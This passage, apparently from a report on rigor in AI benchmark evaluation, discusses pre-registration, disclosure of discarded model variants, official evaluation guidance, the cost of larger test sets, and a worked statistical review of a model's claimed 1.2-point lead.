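### Registering the plan and publishing every run

Pre-registration makes the plan public, with a date, before anyone sees the data. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the paper whatever the results. This deals with both the file-drawer problem and choices made after seeing the data.

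In the mid-1970s, Martin Johnson's *European Journal of Parapsychology* began inviting researchers to submit their designs before collecting data, an early form of the registered report. Richard Wiseman, Caroline Watt and Diana Kornbrot found in 2019 that about 8% of the statistical tests in the journal's registered papers were significant, compared with 28% in its other papers. In psychology, Anne Scheel and colleagues found in 2021 that 44% of registered reports supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Researchers chose whether to register their studies, and they may have done so more often for riskier hypotheses, which would explain part of both gaps.

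In machine learning, pre-registration is still mostly a proposal. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that the field's publication venues don't require it and argues that they should. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes a milder first step, in which authors disclose whether they pre-registered and, if they didn't, justify that choice. Reviewers would ask how many configurations the authors tried, and unregistered results would be labeled "exploratory."

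Some researchers already register their protocols. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, had a registered protocol and lists the departures from it. The paper says the protocol was registered before the manuscript went online. Readers of any registered study should also check that the plan came before the data, since a plan written after the data but before the manuscript offers little protection.

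Researchers can publish every run without revealing the test questions. They can release a table that identifies each item by a code number and shows which versions passed it. Outsiders can then count the versions and run a paired comparison.

### What official bodies ask for and what developers publish

The guidance is recent and voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026, open for comment until the end of March. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends that evaluators state their objectives, report confidence intervals or standard errors, and avoid claims broader than the benchmark supports. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the international network agreed that evaluators should set objectives beforehand and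 called uncertainty estimates "critical."

The network's more detailed July 2026 guidance calls for a power analysis where possible, separate tuning and final items, several trials per item, full logs, and a record of every setting tried and discarded. It also treats pre-registration as best practice, but describes an internal process in which evaluators review and approve the experiments before they get access to the model. Readers outside the organization can't check such a plan. The guidance is for outside evaluators rather than developers, and it doesn't require evaluators to publish their records of discarded settings.

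Developers only partly comply. Miller wrote in 2024 that error bars were "noticeably absent" from ordinary question-and-answer tests. He named Meta's report on Llama 3 as an exception, but judged its intervals for reading tests too narrow because they ignored clustering. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. With errors understated by that much, a lead reported as just significant at the 5% level would have a true p-value between 0.24 and 0.43.

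Disclosure of discarded versions is even weaker. The public learned about Meta's 27 variants from outside researchers, and Arena's rules still let developers keep the results of such variants private.

### Objections to stricter testing

Cost is the most serious objection. Bowyer and colleagues cite a legal benchmark of 510 contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to label. At that price, the 3,900 items needed to detect a 2-point lead would cost about $15 million. Few developers would pay that, and few should, since detecting a 2-point lead is rarely worth that much. A developer who can afford only 500 items can still publish the interval for free. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) calculates sample sizes and corrects for every pair of models compared. In AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's evaluation institute recommends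 first asking which results would change a decision, then starting with light tests.

*Reproducibility* reports that pre-registration can lengthen projects and add stress, though researchers who have used it still recommend it. A company that releases a model every few weeks may find it impractical to write a new plan for each one. It could write one plan per benchmark and reuse it, which would also make its results comparable over time.

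A fixed plan allows exploration, which others worry it would discourage. Many useful findings come from noticing something unexpected. The plan requires the tester to label such a finding as exploratory and confirm it on new items, as Soal's group claimed to do with the two-card shift.

Trade secrecy and public safety are good reasons to withhold some details. A list of discarded versions might show rivals what a company is working on, and test material about weapons or cyberattacks could help criminals. ISED proposes different levels of disclosure for the public, trusted institutions and the developer. Reporting how many versions were tried, and whether anyone used the final items to choose among them, reveals much less than describing their designs. If even the number is sensitive, an outside auditor could confirm it in confidence.

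### Reviewing a lead of 1.2 points

Suppose a developer announces that its model leads by 1.2 points on a 500-item test. The model answered 402 items correctly (80.4%) and the next-best model answered 396 (79.2%), so the lead is six items.

The item-by-item results are the first thing to ask for, because the significance of the new model's six-item lead depends on how many items the models disagreed on. If they disagreed on 76, the new model won 41 to 35, which is 0.7 standard deviations from an even split, and the 95% interval for the lead runs from −2.2 to 4.6 points. If they disagreed on only six and the new model won them all, the p-value would be 0.03. A 7–1 split would not be significant at the 5% level.

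The second is the number of versions the developer tried. If any two versions disagree on 10% of the items, the best of five equally good ones will score about 1.2 points too high on average, which is as large as the entire lead.

| What to ask for | Answer that leaves the claim standing | Answer that weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Results on each item | The new model won nearly every item on which they differed | The items split about evenly, so the lead could easily be luck |
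| Versions tried | One, or several chosen on other items | Five or more chosen on these 500, so selection alone could produce the lead |
| The rival's setup | The same tools, budget and number of attempts | A score copied from elsewhere, so the lead may belong to the setup |
| Stopping rule | 500 items, fixed in advance | Items added until the new model led, so the lead must pass a stricter threshold |
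| Source of the items | Unrelated tasks | 50 groups of ten, so the interval could be up to 1.7 times as wide |
| Dates and transcripts | Items newer than both models, with no cheating found | Six passes with leaked answers, which would erase the lead |
| Other benchmarks run | All reported | Only the wins reported, so the lead may be one lucky result among many |

Good answers in the lower rows can't support the claim if the 76 items on which the models disagree split almost evenly between them. At that rate of disagreement, confirming a true lead of 1.2 points with 90% power would take about 11,000 items. The result can still be useful to a buyer because it makes a large gap in either direction unlikely, so the buyer could reasonably choose on price or speed.

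If the developer tried only one version, it could accurately announce, "We tested one version of our model, once. It solved 402 of 500 tasks and its rival solved 396. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.2 to 4.6 percentage points."
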